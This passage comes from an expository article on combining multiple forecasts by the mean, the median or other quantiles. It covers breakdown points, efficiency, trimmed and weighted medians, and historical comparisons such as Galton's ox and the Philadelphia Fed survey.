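# Combining forecasts by the median or another quantile: protection against erratic models and unequal costs of error

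## What is being combined, and what do the mean, the median and other quantiles do to it?

Forecast combination reduces several forecasts of the same quantity to one. A grocery chain may run seven models of tomorrow's demand for a product, but it has to order one quantity of stock. An electricity company may run a dozen models of tomorrow's load, but it has to schedule one amount of generating capacity. The usual methods of combining forecasts are the mean and the median. Planners who lose more by running short than by having too much sometimes use a higher quantile, such as a value that only a tenth of the forecasts exceed.

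Forecasters call the set of candidate forecasts a pool. In the simplest case each member of the pool is a point forecast, meaning a single number. Suppose a planner has this pool for tomorrow's demand, in units:

96, 98, 99, 101, 103, 104, 480

Six of the seven forecasts are within eight units of each other. The seventh, from a model that used a corrupted sales record, is nearly five times as high as the others. The mean is 1,081 / 7 = 154.4. The median, the middle value when the forecasts are sorted, is 101.

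The mean is a number that no model supports: it lies 50 units above the highest of the six sensible forecasts and 326 below the bad one. Each forecast contributes a seventh of its value to the mean, so a seventh of any error passes straight through. With clean data the last model might have produced 106, and the mean would then have been 101, the same as the median. The bad record added 374 units to one forecast and therefore 53.4 to the mean. If the forecast had been 4,800 instead of 480, the mean would have been 771.6 and the median still 101, because the median depends on the middle forecast and on how many forecasts lie on either side of it, not on how far away they lie. (Statisticians measure this kind of resistance by the breakdown point, the share of a pool that can be arbitrarily wrong before the combined forecast can be arbitrarily wrong.)

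The same property hurts the planner when the outlying forecast is right. If only one model had the date of a street festival among its inputs, its forecast would also be well above the others, and the median would still be 101.

### Why combine forecasts at all

The planner could pick the best model and drop the others, but it is hard to know which one is best. Bosch, Shchur and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting*, ran eleven forecasting models on 50 datasets containing about 90,000 time series. For point forecasts, choosing the model with the best recent record gave errors 2.6% larger on average than taking the median of all eleven. For quantile forecasts, the two approaches performed equally well. But a linear combination with weights fitted to past data cut the point-forecast error by 2.5% relative to the median, and the most elaborate scheme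 cut it by 4.6%.

Combination also helps because errors partly cancel. If demand turns out to be 100, the six forecasts other than the corrupted one miss by −4, −2, −1, +1, +3 and +4. The average miss, ignoring signs, is 2.5 units, but their mean, 100.2, misses by only 0.2. Errors cancel only when forecasts fall on both sides of the outcome. If demand turns out to be 110, all six are too low, and their mean misses by 9.8, exactly the average of the individual misses. In *Forecast combinations*, a review of more than fifty years of work, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) note that models usually learn from overlapping data by similar methods, so their forecasts fall on both sides of the outcome less often than one would like. They trace combination back to Francis Galton, who found in 1906 that the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was very close to the true weight, and credit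 a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger with making it popular.

### Which summary suits which loss

Whether 101 is a better answer than 154.4 depends in the end on how the planner counts errors. Write $x$ for the forecast and $y$ for the outcome. Three ways of charging for an error matter here. Squared error and absolute error are

$$(x-y)^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad |x-y|.$$

Pinball loss charges under-forecasts and over-forecasts at different constant rates per unit, which a level $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets:

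$$L_\alpha(x,y)=\begin{cases}\alpha\,(y-x) & \text{if } y>x\\ (1-\alpha)\,(x-y) & \text{if } y\le x\end{cases}$$

At $\alpha = 0.9$, the pinball loss is 9 for a forecast that is ten units too low and 1 for a forecast that is ten units too high. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the loss is half the absolute error, so it is 5 for both forecasts.

A quantile at level $\alpha$ is, roughly, the value that the outcome stays below with probability $\alpha$, and the median is the quantile at level 0.5. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) gives an exact definition that also covers distributions with jumps. It defines a quantile at level $\alpha$ as any value $x$ such that the probability of an outcome below $x$ is at most $\alpha$ and the probability of an outcome at or below $x$ is at least $\alpha$. The mean of the outcome's distribution minimises average squared error, the median minimises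 average absolute error, and the $\alpha$-quantile minimises average pinball loss at level $\alpha$.

The $\alpha$-quantile minimizes expected pinball loss. Raising the forecast slightly adds $1-\alpha$ per unit to the loss if the outcome lies below the forecast, which happens with some probability $F$, and subtracts $\alpha$ per unit if the outcome lies above it. Raising the forecast therefore reduces expected loss while $\alpha(1-F)$ exceeds $(1-\alpha)F$, which holds when $F$ is less than $\alpha$, so expected loss is smallest where $F=\alpha$. For a planner whose costs have this shape, the right quantile level $\alpha$ is the critical fractile, the unit cost of shortage divided by the sum of the unit costs of shortage and surplus.

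Scoring forecasts of the mean by absolute error can rank an informed forecaster below one who reports the same number every day, as Gneiting showed with a simulation. He generated 100,000 days of a very volatile asset price and compared an informed forecaster, who knew the process behind the price and reported its true mean each day, with a "pessimist" who always reported 0.05. The informed forecaster had a much lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. This happened because the price distribution was lopsided, with a median less than half its mean, and the median minimises expected absolute error. A forecaster with the same knowledge who reported the median had an absolute error of 0.86. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) reports a similar reversal, in which the best two of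 five forecasters swapped places when absolute error was applied to their means and swapped back when it was applied to their medians.

These results concern the distribution of the outcome, but the seven forecasts in the pool are estimates of tomorrow's demand, not draws from its distribution. Their spread measures disagreement between models, whereas outcome uncertainty is the spread of demand around a well-made forecast. If all seven models were near-copies and gave 101, every quantile of the pool, even the 0.99 quantile, would be 101, however much demand varies from day to day.

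### Four operations

A **cross-model quantile** is a quantile taken across the models' point forecasts, and the median is the one at level 0.5. For the seven forecasts, the 0.75 quantile is 104, since six of the seven (86%) lie at or below 104 and only five (71%) lie at or below 103. The 0.9 quantile is 480, because only 86% of the forecasts lie at or below 104. Software that interpolates between neighbouring forecasts may give 254.4 instead, which is hardly more useful. A planner who moves from the median to a high quantile out of caution can therefore end up with the corrupted forecast.

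**Quantile averaging.** Here every model has to supply more than one number. A quantile forecast is the value that, according to a model, the outcome will stay below with a stated probability. Three models might supply quantile forecasts at three levels, as in the upper part of this table:

| | Level 0.1 | Level 0.5 | Level 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 98 | 106 |
| Model B | 92 | 101 | 110 |
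| Model C | 94 | 104 | 150 |
| Quantile averaging (mean of each column) | 92 | 101 | 122 |
| Median of quantiles (median of each column) | 92 | 101 | 110 |

Quantile averaging takes the mean of each column, so the combined 0.9 quantile forecast is (106 + 110 + 150) / 3 = 122. The result is also a set of quantile forecasts, so it describes the spread of possible demand as well as its median.

Probability averaging, or the linear pool, instead fixes a value of demand and averages the models' probabilities that demand will stay below it. If one model gives demand a 90% chance of staying below 110 and another gives it a 70% chance, the average is 80%. Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026), in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, explain the difference by what each method assumes. Quantile averaging treats the models' distributions as uncertain estimates of a single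 true one, so it averages out disagreement between them as if it were sampling error. Probability averaging treats them as alternative accounts of the future, any of which might be true, so it keeps the disagreement. The choice affects calibration (how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies) and sharpness (how narrow the predictive distribution is).

**Median of quantiles.** The planner takes the median of each column of the table instead of the mean. Model C's very high upper quantile then has no extra influence, and the combined 0.9 quantile forecast is 110. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) studied this operation for the U.S. COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly forecasts from many research teams. For deaths, each team supplied forecasts at 23 quantile levels. Some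 teams occasionally submitted erratic forecasts because of software errors, wrong assumptions or oddities in the reported data. This is the planner's problem with the 480, but at every level of a distribution.

**Quantile regression averaging.** This operation starts from point forecasts, as the cross-model quantile does, but it also needs a record of past forecasts and what then happened. For a chosen level $\alpha$, the planner fits a regression

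$$\hat{Q}(\alpha)=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_7x_7,$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_7$ are the seven point forecasts, and picks the coefficients that give the smallest total pinball loss over the past days. Each level has its own coefficients. According to *Isotonic Quantile Regression Averaging for uncertainty quantification of electricity price forecasts* (2025), Weron and Nowotarski introduced the method, which has since become an established way to attach uncertainty to electricity price forecasts. That paper fits 99 separate regressions, one per percentile. Because nothing ties the separate fits together, the forecast for a higher level can come out below the forecast for a lower one, and the usual repair is to sort them.

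In a simple case, the only regressor is the median of the pool, its coefficient is fixed at 1, and the past record is used only to fit the constant $\beta_0$. Suppose that on the last eleven days actual demand minus the median forecast was, in ascending order, −9, −7, −5, −3, −1, 0, 1, 3, 5, 8 and 13. The constant with the smallest total pinball loss at level 0.9 is 8. Tomorrow's median forecast is 101, so the 0.9 quantile forecast is 101 + 8 = 109.

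By contrast, even after someone notices and deletes the corrupted forecast, the 0.9 quantile of the remaining six is 104. On three of the eleven past days, demand exceeded the median forecast by more than 3 units. If tomorrow is like those eleven days, a stock of 104 will run out about 27% of the time, not 10%. This happens because the six forecasts are closer to each other than any of them is to demand.

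### Two operations under one name

The literature uses "quantile averaging" for two of these operations. *Forecast-Then-Optimize Deep Learning Methods* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a survey aimed at business forecasting, uses it for the cross-model quantile. The survey presents this as a generalisation of the median, with the forecasts aggregated at a level such as 0.1, 0.25 or 0.9, and recommends it for inventory and energy planning, where forecasting too high and forecasting too low cost different amounts.

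Most other authors mean the average of the models' own quantile forecasts. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, call this "averaging quantiles" and compare it with averaging probabilities. Wang and colleagues call it "quantile averaging" in their review, as does *Flusion* (2024), a paper on influenza forecasting, which also gives the name "Vincent ensembling". *Learning to forecast* (2022), which describes a student forecasting course, calls it the "mean ensemble" and calls the median of quantiles the "median ensemble". Quantile regression averaging is easily confused with these methods because of its name, but it is a regression.

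The confusion also appears in the examples. Jiang and colleagues illustrate their version with the COVID-19 work of Ray and colleagues, but Ray and colleagues took the median of quantile forecasts at each quantile level, not a quantile across point forecasts.

The name "quantile averaging" is better kept for its older meaning, and "cross-model quantile" is a clearer label for what Jiang and colleagues describe. The safest way to check a recommendation to use "quantile averaging at 0.9" is to see whether the inputs are point forecasts or quantile forecasts, because the result is 480 with the planner's seven point forecasts and 122 with the quantile forecasts in the table.

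## How does the median keep an erratic model from spoiling the forecast?

The median depends only on the middle of the ranked forecasts, so it stays within the range of the sensible forecasts as long as they outnumber the bad ones.

Suppose the corrupted sales record reaches more of the planner's models, starting with the one that gave 104 and working down, and that every model that reads it gives 480:

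| Models giving 480 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 154.4 | 101 |
| 2 | 208.1 | 101 |
| 3 | 262.0 | 101 |
| 4 | 316.1 | 480 |

The mean gets worse by about 54 units with each failure. The median does not change until the fourth failure, when it jumps to 480, much worse than the mean.

The median stays at exactly 101 partly by luck. If the models that gave 96 and 98 had failed, instead of those that gave 104 and 103, the median would be 104. But it could not have gone any higher. Three failures in a pool of seven leave four sound forecasts, so at least four of the seven are at or below the highest sound one. The median is the fourth-lowest forecast, so it cannot be above the highest sound one. By the same reasoning, it cannot be below the lowest sound one.

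### The breakdown point

A set of MIT course notes, *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003), gives an exact definition for a pool of fixed size. Let an adversary replace $j$ of the $n$ forecasts with any numbers at all. The breakdown point is the largest share $j/n$ for which the combined forecast stays within some fixed limits whatever the adversary does. For the mean it is 0, because control of one forecast is enough to send the mean anywhere. For the $k$-th lowest forecast in the pool it is

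$$\frac{\min(k-1,\;n-k)}{n}.$$

In a pool of $n$ forecasts, $k$ erratic ones can push the $k$-th lowest down without limit, and $n-k+1$ can push it up without limit. That forecast therefore survives one failure fewer than the smaller of those two numbers. The median of seven has $k=4$ and survives three failures, which gives it a breakdown point of 3/7, or 43%. The breakdown point falls to 0 for the highest and lowest forecasts, so a quantile far from the median offers little protection. In a pool of six, the median is the average of the third and fourth forecasts and survives two failures, the same number as in a pool of five.

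No reasonable rule can withstand the failure of half the models. The notes prove this for every rule that rises by ten units when all the forecasts rise by ten. Suppose three of six models give about 100 and the other three about 480. A rule that could withstand three failures would have to stay near 100, because the models at 480 might be broken, and also near 480, because the models at 100 might be.

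Some authors instead define the breakdown point as the smallest share of bad values that can do unlimited damage. *Non-asymptotic analysis and inference for an outlyingness induced winsorized mean* uses this definition, which Donoho and Huber gave in 1983. By this definition, the mean of seven forecasts has a breakdown point of 1/7 and the median 4/7. Under either definition, the median's breakdown point approaches one half as the pool grows, which is why textbooks usually give it as 50%.

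The breakdown point measures how many failures a combination can tolerate, but not how likely they are. Wang, Kang and Li (2022), in *Another look at forecast trimming for combinations*, warn that a larger pool is more likely to let an outlier in. If each of seven models fails on 5% of days, independently of the others, at least one fails on 30% of days, distorting the mean. At least four must fail to spoil the median, and four or more fail only about once in 5,000 days.

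That calculation assumes that models go wrong independently, which is often false. On 15 February 2021, the data on COVID-19 deaths in Ohio contained a large spike. By 22 February, a revision had spread the spike back over earlier weeks. Ray and colleagues plot forecasts that two teams made on 15 February, and they differ by several orders of magnitude. A spike like that appears in the input of every model that uses the series. How many models it throws off depends on how they treat odd data, and the median is safe only if most of them treat it sensibly.

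### Two guarantees

The breakdown point describes protection against extreme forecasts. The mean and the median each also have a guarantee that holds even when no forecast is extreme, whatever the outcome and wherever the forecasts came from. Manski (2010), in *When consensus choice dominates individualism*, proves both guarantees and notes that McNees had pointed them out for economic forecasts in 1992.

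**The mean.** For any convex loss, the loss of the mean is at most the average loss of the pool. A loss is convex in the forecast if a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Squared error, absolute error and pinball loss all qualify. Write $\bar{x}$ for the mean of the forecasts $x_1,\dots,x_n$. The claim is

$$L(\bar{x},y)\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(x_i,y).$$

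To prove it, fix the outcome $y$. Because the loss is convex, there is a straight line that touches its graph at $\bar{x}$ and nowhere rises above it. If that line has slope $s$, then for every forecast

$$L(x_i,y)\;\ge\;L(\bar{x},y)+s\,(x_i-\bar{x}).$$

Now average both sides over the pool. The deviations $x_i-\bar{x}$ sum to zero, so the term with $s$ drops out and the claim remains.

Using the mean is at least as good, on average, as picking one of the forecasts at random. Manski thinks this arithmetic accounts for the often-reported success of averaging, which researchers had tried to explain in other ways. That seems right, but the inequality compares the mean with the average performance of the forecasts, not with a typical forecast or the best one.

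When one model has gone wrong, the mean can be much less accurate than most of the models it combines. Suppose demand turns out to be 100. The planner's seven forecasts miss by 4, 2, 1, 1, 3, 4 and 380 units, an average of 56.4, and their mean misses by 54.4. The mean is guaranteed to miss by no more than the models do on average, but that is of almost no use here because 380 of the 395 units of error come from one model. Each of the other six beats the mean by at least 50 units.

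If the loss function is not convex, the mean forecast's loss can exceed the average loss of the individual forecasts. Suppose the supplier takes back, at full price, any surplus beyond 50 units, so that no surplus costs the planner more than 50. The seven individual losses are then 4, 2, 1, 1, 3, 4 and 50, which average 9.3, while the mean forecast's loss is 50.

The median does at least as well as half of the forecasts in the pool, for any loss that never falls as the forecast moves away from the outcome in either direction. This holds even if the loss is not convex, as with the supplier's cap, or not symmetric, as when a shortage costs nine times as much as a surplus.

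If the median $m$ equals the outcome, no forecast can do better. If $m$ is below the outcome, at least half of the forecasts are at or below $m$. These forecasts are at least as far below the outcome as $m$ is, so their losses are at least as large. If $m$ is above the outcome, the same holds for the forecasts at or above $m$, which also make up at least half of the pool. So on every occasion, the median does at least as well as at least half of the forecasts.

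When demand is 110, for instance, the median of 101 is nine units too low. The forecasts of 96, 98 and 99 are even lower, and together with the 101 itself they make up the half that the median equals or beats. The forecasts of 103 and 104 are closer than the median.

This guarantee concerns how many models the median matches, not the size of the differences in loss. Manski notes that it does not settle whether the median beats the pool's average loss, and sometimes the median does not. But if no loss is negative, the median's loss is at most twice the pool's average, because at least half of the models have a loss no smaller than the median's.

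The median's guarantee also holds only for each forecast separately, whereas the mean's also holds for average errors over time. Suppose that on each of three days, a different one of three models is exactly right and the other two are both ten units too high. The median is ten units too high every day, while each model misses by an average of 6.7 units. The median therefore matches two of the three models every day but has a larger average error than any of them. The mean misses by 6.7 units each day.

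Steinhardt and Jagadeesan's *Combining Forecasts (Part 1)* describes a milder case from a class. On one question, the median of the students' forecasts beat 61.0% of the students and the mean beat 67.8%. Over five questions, the median beat 68.4% and the mean beat 91.5%. Five questions from one class are very little evidence about accuracy, but the results fit the arithmetic.

### What the protection costs

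When no model is erratic, the median discards information that the mean uses. Suppose each forecast equals the outcome plus an error, and the errors are independent draws from one normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The mean of $n$ forecasts then has an error variance of $\sigma^2/n$, while the median's is about $\pi\sigma^2/(2n)$ when $n$ is large. The median's efficiency relative to the mean is the ratio of these variances, $2/\pi$ or about 64%, so the median of 100 such forecasts is about as accurate as the mean of 64.

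The median loses less efficiency relative to the mean when the pool of models is small. The National Bureau of Standards' *Tables Describing Small-Sample Properties of the Mean, Median, Standard Deviation* (Eisenhart, Deming and Martin, 1963) give the ratio of the median's standard deviation to the mean's as 1.160 for three values and 1.214 for seven, rising towards 1.25 as the number of values grows. Squaring and inverting these ratios gives efficiencies of 74% for three models and 68% for seven.

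Whether the number of models is odd or even also matters. For errors with a standard deviation of 1, SAS Institute's documentation page *STDMED Function* (1999) lists the median's standard deviation as 0.463 for six values, 0.459 for seven and 0.410 for eight. A seventh model therefore barely improves accuracy, but it raises the number of failed models the median can withstand from two to three. An eighth reduces the standard deviation by about a tenth but adds no protection.

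All of this assumes that the models' errors are independent, which they are not. More realistically, each model's error has a shared part, which arises because all the models miss the same heatwave or rely on the same late data, and an individual part. The shared part shifts every forecast by the same amount, so it shifts the mean and the median by that amount too. Any difference between the mean and the median therefore comes from the individual parts.

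Let both parts have a standard deviation of 10, let them be independent and normal, and let the pool have ten models. For the mean, the individual part has a variance of $100/10=10$. For the median of ten, SAS Institute's figure is 0.3719, so the variance is $100\times0.3719^2=13.83$. The root mean squared errors, meaning the square roots of the average squared errors, are

$$\sqrt{100+10}=10.49\quad\text{for the mean,}\qquad\sqrt{100+13.83}=10.67\quad\text{for the median.}$$

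The median's error is 1.7% larger. Without the shared part it would have been 17.6% larger, 3.72 against 3.16. The same calculation for other sizes of shared error, with everything else unchanged, gives this:

| Standard deviation of the shared error | Error of the mean | Error of the median | Extra error from using the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.16 | 3.72 | 17.6% |
| 5 | 5.92 | 6.23 | 5.3% |
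| 10 | 10.49 | 10.67 | 1.7% |
| 20 | 20.25 | 20.34 | 0.5% |

The median's 64% efficiency is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy a planner would lose by using it. The median adds little error compared with the mean in the pools where combining helps least. In the last row, a single model has an error of 22.4, and averaging ten models reduces it only to 20.2.

In the pool with two equal parts, the median's expected squared error is 3.83 higher than the mean's on an ordinary day. If one of the ten models overshoots by an extra 380 units, as the planner's seventh model did, the mean rises by 38 units, which adds 1,444 to its expected squared error that day. If the small shift in the median is ignored, the two methods do equally well when such a failure happens once in 377 days. By this measure, the median is the better choice for a planner who expects more than about one bad feed a year.

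When independent errors are not normal, the median can be more accurate than the mean. Eisenhart, Deming and Martin also tabulated a double-exponential distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails than the normal. The median was the better estimate of its centre at nearly every sample size and probability level, and the mean was better only far out in the tails with three or five values. Cook's *Example of efficiency for mean vs. median* uses Student's t-distribution, whose tails get thinner as a parameter called the degrees of freedom rises. With one degree of freedom, the median settles on a value as the sample grows, but the mean never does. In large pools, the variance of the mean is 1.6 times that of the median at three degrees of freedom, but about 4% lower than the median's at five.

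### What the median cannot repair

The median cannot remove an error that all the models share, because it only helps when their forecasts differ. If all ten models learned from data that predate a price rise, all ten forecasts may be 15 units too high, and their median will be too.

Fat-tailed errors do not favor the median when they come from shocks to the quantity being forecast. A shock of 300 units to demand shifts every model's error by 300 units, and no quantile across the models can remove it. Cheng, Wang and Yang (2018) study this case in *Forecast Combination Under Heavy-Tailed Errors* and warn that a simple average may perform very poorly when errors have fat tails. They instead learn weights from each model's past errors, using a formula that does not penalize a model heavily for an occasional huge miss.

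The median can mislead when most of the models are near-duplicates. Suppose three unrelated models forecast 98, 100 and 101, and four versions of one machine-learning model forecast 118, 119, 119 and 120. The median is 118 and the mean is 110.7. If demand turns out to be 100, the median is off by 18 and the mean by 10.7. Because the four versions are a majority, the median must fall within their range, and the other three forecasts could take any value below 118 without changing it. If the planner had kept only one version, with a forecast of 119, the median would have been 100.5.

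Pools easily fill up with near-copies, because running the same model with another setting takes little work. To decide which models to drop, Wang, Kang and Li measure the distance between two models by the average squared difference between their forecasts, which is zero for identical models. Winkler and Lichtendahl (2020), in *Why do some combinations perform better than others?*, screened the nine methods behind the best combination in the M4 forecasting competition. They removed those with low accuracy or highly correlated errors and averaged the rest after cutting off the extremes, which did almost as well as the full combination. But Wang, Kang and Li conclude from their own experiments that a planner who thins out a pool does not always have to consider diversity. That is plausible for the mean, where four copies among seven models get four sevenths of the weight, but the median of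 those seven always equals the copies' forecast.

**Lopsided pools.** The median and the mean of a pool agree, roughly, when the forecasts spread evenly to both sides. Many pools do not. Suppose the forecasts are

90, 92, 94, 96, 100, 115, 134

with a median of 96 and a mean of 103, and that the pool has about this shape every day. The two are then always seven units apart, so they cannot both be right on average. Which one is nearer the truth depends on why the top two models are high. If they extrapolate growth too eagerly, the median is right to discount them. If they are the only models that take promotions into account, the median will leave the shelves short day after day. Only the record of past outcomes can decide between these. A planner who finds that demand has exceeded the median by seven units on average can add the seven units back and keep the protection.

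The median can do worse than the mean when the outlying forecast is right. Suppose the 480 came from the only model that had the date of the street festival, and demand does reach 480. The median misses by 379 units and the mean by 325.6. Since no forecast was too high, the mean's miss equals the average miss of the models in the pool. The median therefore does worse than the average model, though its miss can never be more than twice the average. The mean also forecasts poorly here, because it gives the one informed model only a seventh of the weight. Its forecast of 154.4 is wrong whether or not there is a festival.

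The seven numbers are the same whether the cause is the festival or the corrupted record, so no rule that uses only those numbers can distinguish the two. But a planner who computes both 154.4 and 101 can see from the gap that something needs checking, and can then look at the seventh model's input.

### Between the mean and the median

Several methods give up less accuracy than the median and tolerate fewer failures. Write $x_{(1)}\le x_{(2)}\le\dots\le x_{(n)}$ for the forecasts in ascending order.

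The **trimmed mean** drops the $K$ lowest and the $K$ highest forecasts and averages the rest:

$$\frac{1}{n-2K}\sum_{i=K+1}^{n-K}x_{(i)}.$$

Weiss, Raviv and Roetzer (2018), in *Forecast Combinations in R using the ForecastComb Package*, describe the trimmed mean as an interpolation between the mean, where $K=0$, and the median, where only the middle is left. They typically trim 10% from each end. In a large pool with independent normal errors, this keeps 94% of the mean's efficiency, while trimming 25% from each end keeps 84%. In a small pool, 10% can be less than one forecast. It is 0.7 of a forecast in a pool of seven, so code that rounds down, like the code in Steinhardt and Jagadeesan's notes, drops nothing and returns the ordinary mean.

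The **winsorized mean** keeps all $n$ places but pulls the extremes in. It replaces each of the $K$ lowest forecasts with the lowest one that remains, and each of the $K$ highest with the highest one that remains:

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[K\,x_{(K+1)}+\sum_{i=K+1}^{n-K}x_{(i)}+K\,x_{(n-K)}\right].$$

This formula is from the help page for ForecastComb's *comb_WA*, because the version printed in the article by Weiss and colleagues has a misprint. *A knapsack for collective decision-making* (2024) points out that with three forecasts and $K=1$, the trimmed and winsorized means both equal the median.

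The trimmed and winsorized means protect against at most $K$ failures. With the planner's original pool and $K=1$, both give 101, the same as the median. If a second model gives 480, making the pool 96, 98, 99, 101, 103, 480, 480, trimming one forecast from each end leaves a 480 in, and the trimmed mean is 176.2. The winsorized mean is 208.4, no better than the ordinary mean of 208.1. With $K=2$, both methods give 101 again. Steinhardt and Jagadeesan also give a version of trimming that drops the forecasts furthest from the mean, whichever side they are on. Dropping two forecasts this way removes both 480s and leaves an average of 99.4.

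Jose and Winkler (2008), in *Simple robust averages of forecasts*, suggest trimming 10–30% of the forecasts or winsorizing 15–45%, and more when the forecasts differ more from each other. In their data, both methods were slightly more accurate than the mean and made large errors less likely. With seven models, trimming one forecast from each end removes 29% of them, which is within the suggested range.

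Trimming can remove forecasts from only one end of the pool. *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (2025) compares several trimmed means on 90 forecasts of how much an investor in the FTSE 100 share index might lose on a bad day. One version trims only the higher forecasts, by an amount chosen afresh at each date. The chosen amounts suggested that the pool was not pessimistic enough, increasingly so over time. This pool also seems lopsided, and here past data, instead of a fixed rule, determined which end to trim.

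A Huber estimator has the same breakdown point as the median, as the MIT notes prove, but it also uses the distances between the sound forecasts. It finds the number $\theta$ at which the deviations $x_i-\theta$ sum to zero, as they do for the mean, but counts any deviation larger than a set limit as equal to that limit. In the pool with two forecasts of 480, a limit of five units gives 101.5. The capped deviations are then −5, −3.5, −2.5, −0.5, 1.5, 5 and 5. The limit should depend on how far apart the forecasts usually are, and the planner has to measure that robustly too. The notes use the median distance of the forecasts from their own median, which is 3 units in this pool despite the two failures.

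The **weighted median** is for a planner who trusts some models more than others. Give each forecast a weight $w_i$ of zero or more, with the weights adding up to 1, and let $w_{(i)}$ be the weight of the $i$-th lowest forecast. The weighted median is

$$x_{(k)},\quad\text{where } k \text{ is the smallest number with}\quad\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_{(i)}\ge\tfrac{1}{2}.$$

With equal weights and an odd number of models, the weighted median is the ordinary median. Suppose a planner's seven models, from lowest forecast to highest, have weights of 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10. The running total of the weights rises from 0.45 at the forecast of 101 to 0.70 at 103, passing 0.5, so the weighted median is 103. The weighted mean is 139.0, because the highest forecast, 480, contributes 48 to it.

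A weighted median's protection depends on the total weight of the failed models, not their number. If these models together hold less than half of the weight, they cannot move the weighted median outside the range of the sound models' forecasts. But if one model has a weight of 0.6, the weighted median is that model's forecast. Weights can also limit the influence of near-duplicates. In the pool with four versions of one model, the planner can give each unrelated model a weight of 1/4 and split the last quarter among the four versions. The weighted median is then 100, compared with an ordinary median of 118.

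Weights based on past accuracy are only as reliable as the record behind them. Ray and colleagues tested weighted medians of this kind on COVID-19 forecasts, where some teams went from among the best to among the worst within a few weeks.

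## Is the median more accurate than the mean in practice?

On most data, the mean and median of a pool of forecasts differ in accuracy by a few percent at most, and neither is consistently better. The median has been clearly more accurate in small pools where one model sometimes fails badly, while the mean has often been slightly more accurate in large panels of economists. People have argued about the choice since the first published comparison in 1907.

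### Galton's ox

In 1906, visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth paid sixpence each to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. Galton discarded 13 defective or illegible cards and ranked the other 787. He reported in *Nature* that the median guess was 1207 lb, 9 lb more than the actual weight of 1198 lb. He preferred the median on the principle of "one vote one value", because a majority of the voters would consider any other figure too low or too high.

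Two weeks later the journal printed an objection from a reader named Hooker, who thought the mean would have been closer. Hooker did not have the individual guesses, so he averaged the percentiles in Galton's table and got about 1196 lb. Galton replied that the exact mean was 1197 lb, but did not mention that this was only 1 lb from the weight he had published.

The mean was even more accurate than Galton's published figures implied. In *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, Wallis (2014) went back to Galton's worksheets and found slips in those figures. The ox weighed 1197 lb, which was exactly the mean guess, while the median was 1208 lb, 11 lb too high. Trimming would not have helped because, as Wallis notes, cutting more guesses from both ends only moves the estimate from 1197 lb towards 1208 lb.

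The mean was exactly right by luck, but the 11 lb gap between the mean and the median was not luck. The guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 lb, so the mean of 787 of them has a standard error of only about 2 lb. The gap came from skew in the guesses. A quarter were at or below 1162 lb, which is 46 lb under the median, and a quarter were at or above 1236 lb, only 28 lb over it. The low guesses were generally further from the median than the high ones, and they pulled the mean down, in this case towards the true weight.

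The guesses also had fat tails, which usually makes the median a good estimate of the centre of a distribution. The median may well have been close to the centre of these guesses, but the ox's weight was not. If the ox had weighed 1208 lb, the same 787 guesses would now be the standard example in favour of the median.

### Economic forecasts

Economists have decades of forecasts to work with, but in their review Wang and colleagues find little consensus on whether the median is more accurate than the mean. Agnew recommended the median in 1985, McNees found no significant difference in 1992, and the results of Stock and Watson's 2004 study of output growth in seven countries favoured the mean.

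Every quarter, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asks about 40 professional forecasters for their projections of the American economy and publishes the median as the consensus. In *Battle of the Forecasts*, a research brief that the bank revised in 2021, Mboup and Wurtzel (2018) tested whether the mean would have been more accurate. They compared the two using forecasts from 1968 to 2016 for six variables, at five horizons from the current quarter to four quarters ahead. They repeated the comparison with four different sample periods and, because statistical agencies revise their figures, with several releases of the official data.

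A Diebold–Mariano test was run for each case to check whether the average quarterly difference between the two methods' squared errors was too far from zero to put down to chance. At the 10% significance level, the mean was significantly more accurate in 69 of 420 tests and the median in 25. The other 326 tests detected no difference.

| Variable | Tests in which the mean was significantly better | Tests in which the median was significantly better |
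|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP | 24 | 2 |
| GDP price index | 21 | 0 |
| Industrial production | 12 | 0 |
| Real GDP | 8 | 5 |
| Unemployment rate | 0 | 4 |
| Housing starts | 4 | 14 |

If the two methods were equally accurate, about 42 of the 420 tests would be significant by chance, but 94 were, so some of the differences are probably real. The 69 to 25 split is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because many of the tests reuse the same forecasts. For example, the 2005–2016 period lies within the 1991–2016 period, and all 14 of the median's wins for housing starts come from these two periods.

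The differences in root mean squared error were also small, usually below 5%. For housing starts between 1968 and 1990, the mean's error was 0.5% higher than the median's at the shortest horizon and 3.5% lower at the longest.

Mboup and Wurtzel concluded that the bank could keep the median because it guards against typing errors in the panellists' submissions. Their test may understate the value of that protection, because the bank's staff correct typing errors when they find them, sometimes long after the survey. The mean in the test may therefore have contained fewer errors than a mean published on the day would have. But Mboup and Wurtzel describe such errors as rare and almost always minor in their effect on the consensus. A panellist who typed 25 instead of 2.5 for GDP growth would raise the mean of 40 forecasts by about 0.56 percentage points. That would mislead readers of one quarter's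 release but would hardly change an average over five decades.

### Thousands of series and no one to check them

A retailer with hundreds of thousands of products forecasts each one with a handful of automatic methods, and nobody looks at most of the forecasts. Wild forecasts are therefore more common than in a panel of 40 economists, and each one has more weight in the mean because there are fewer forecasts to average.

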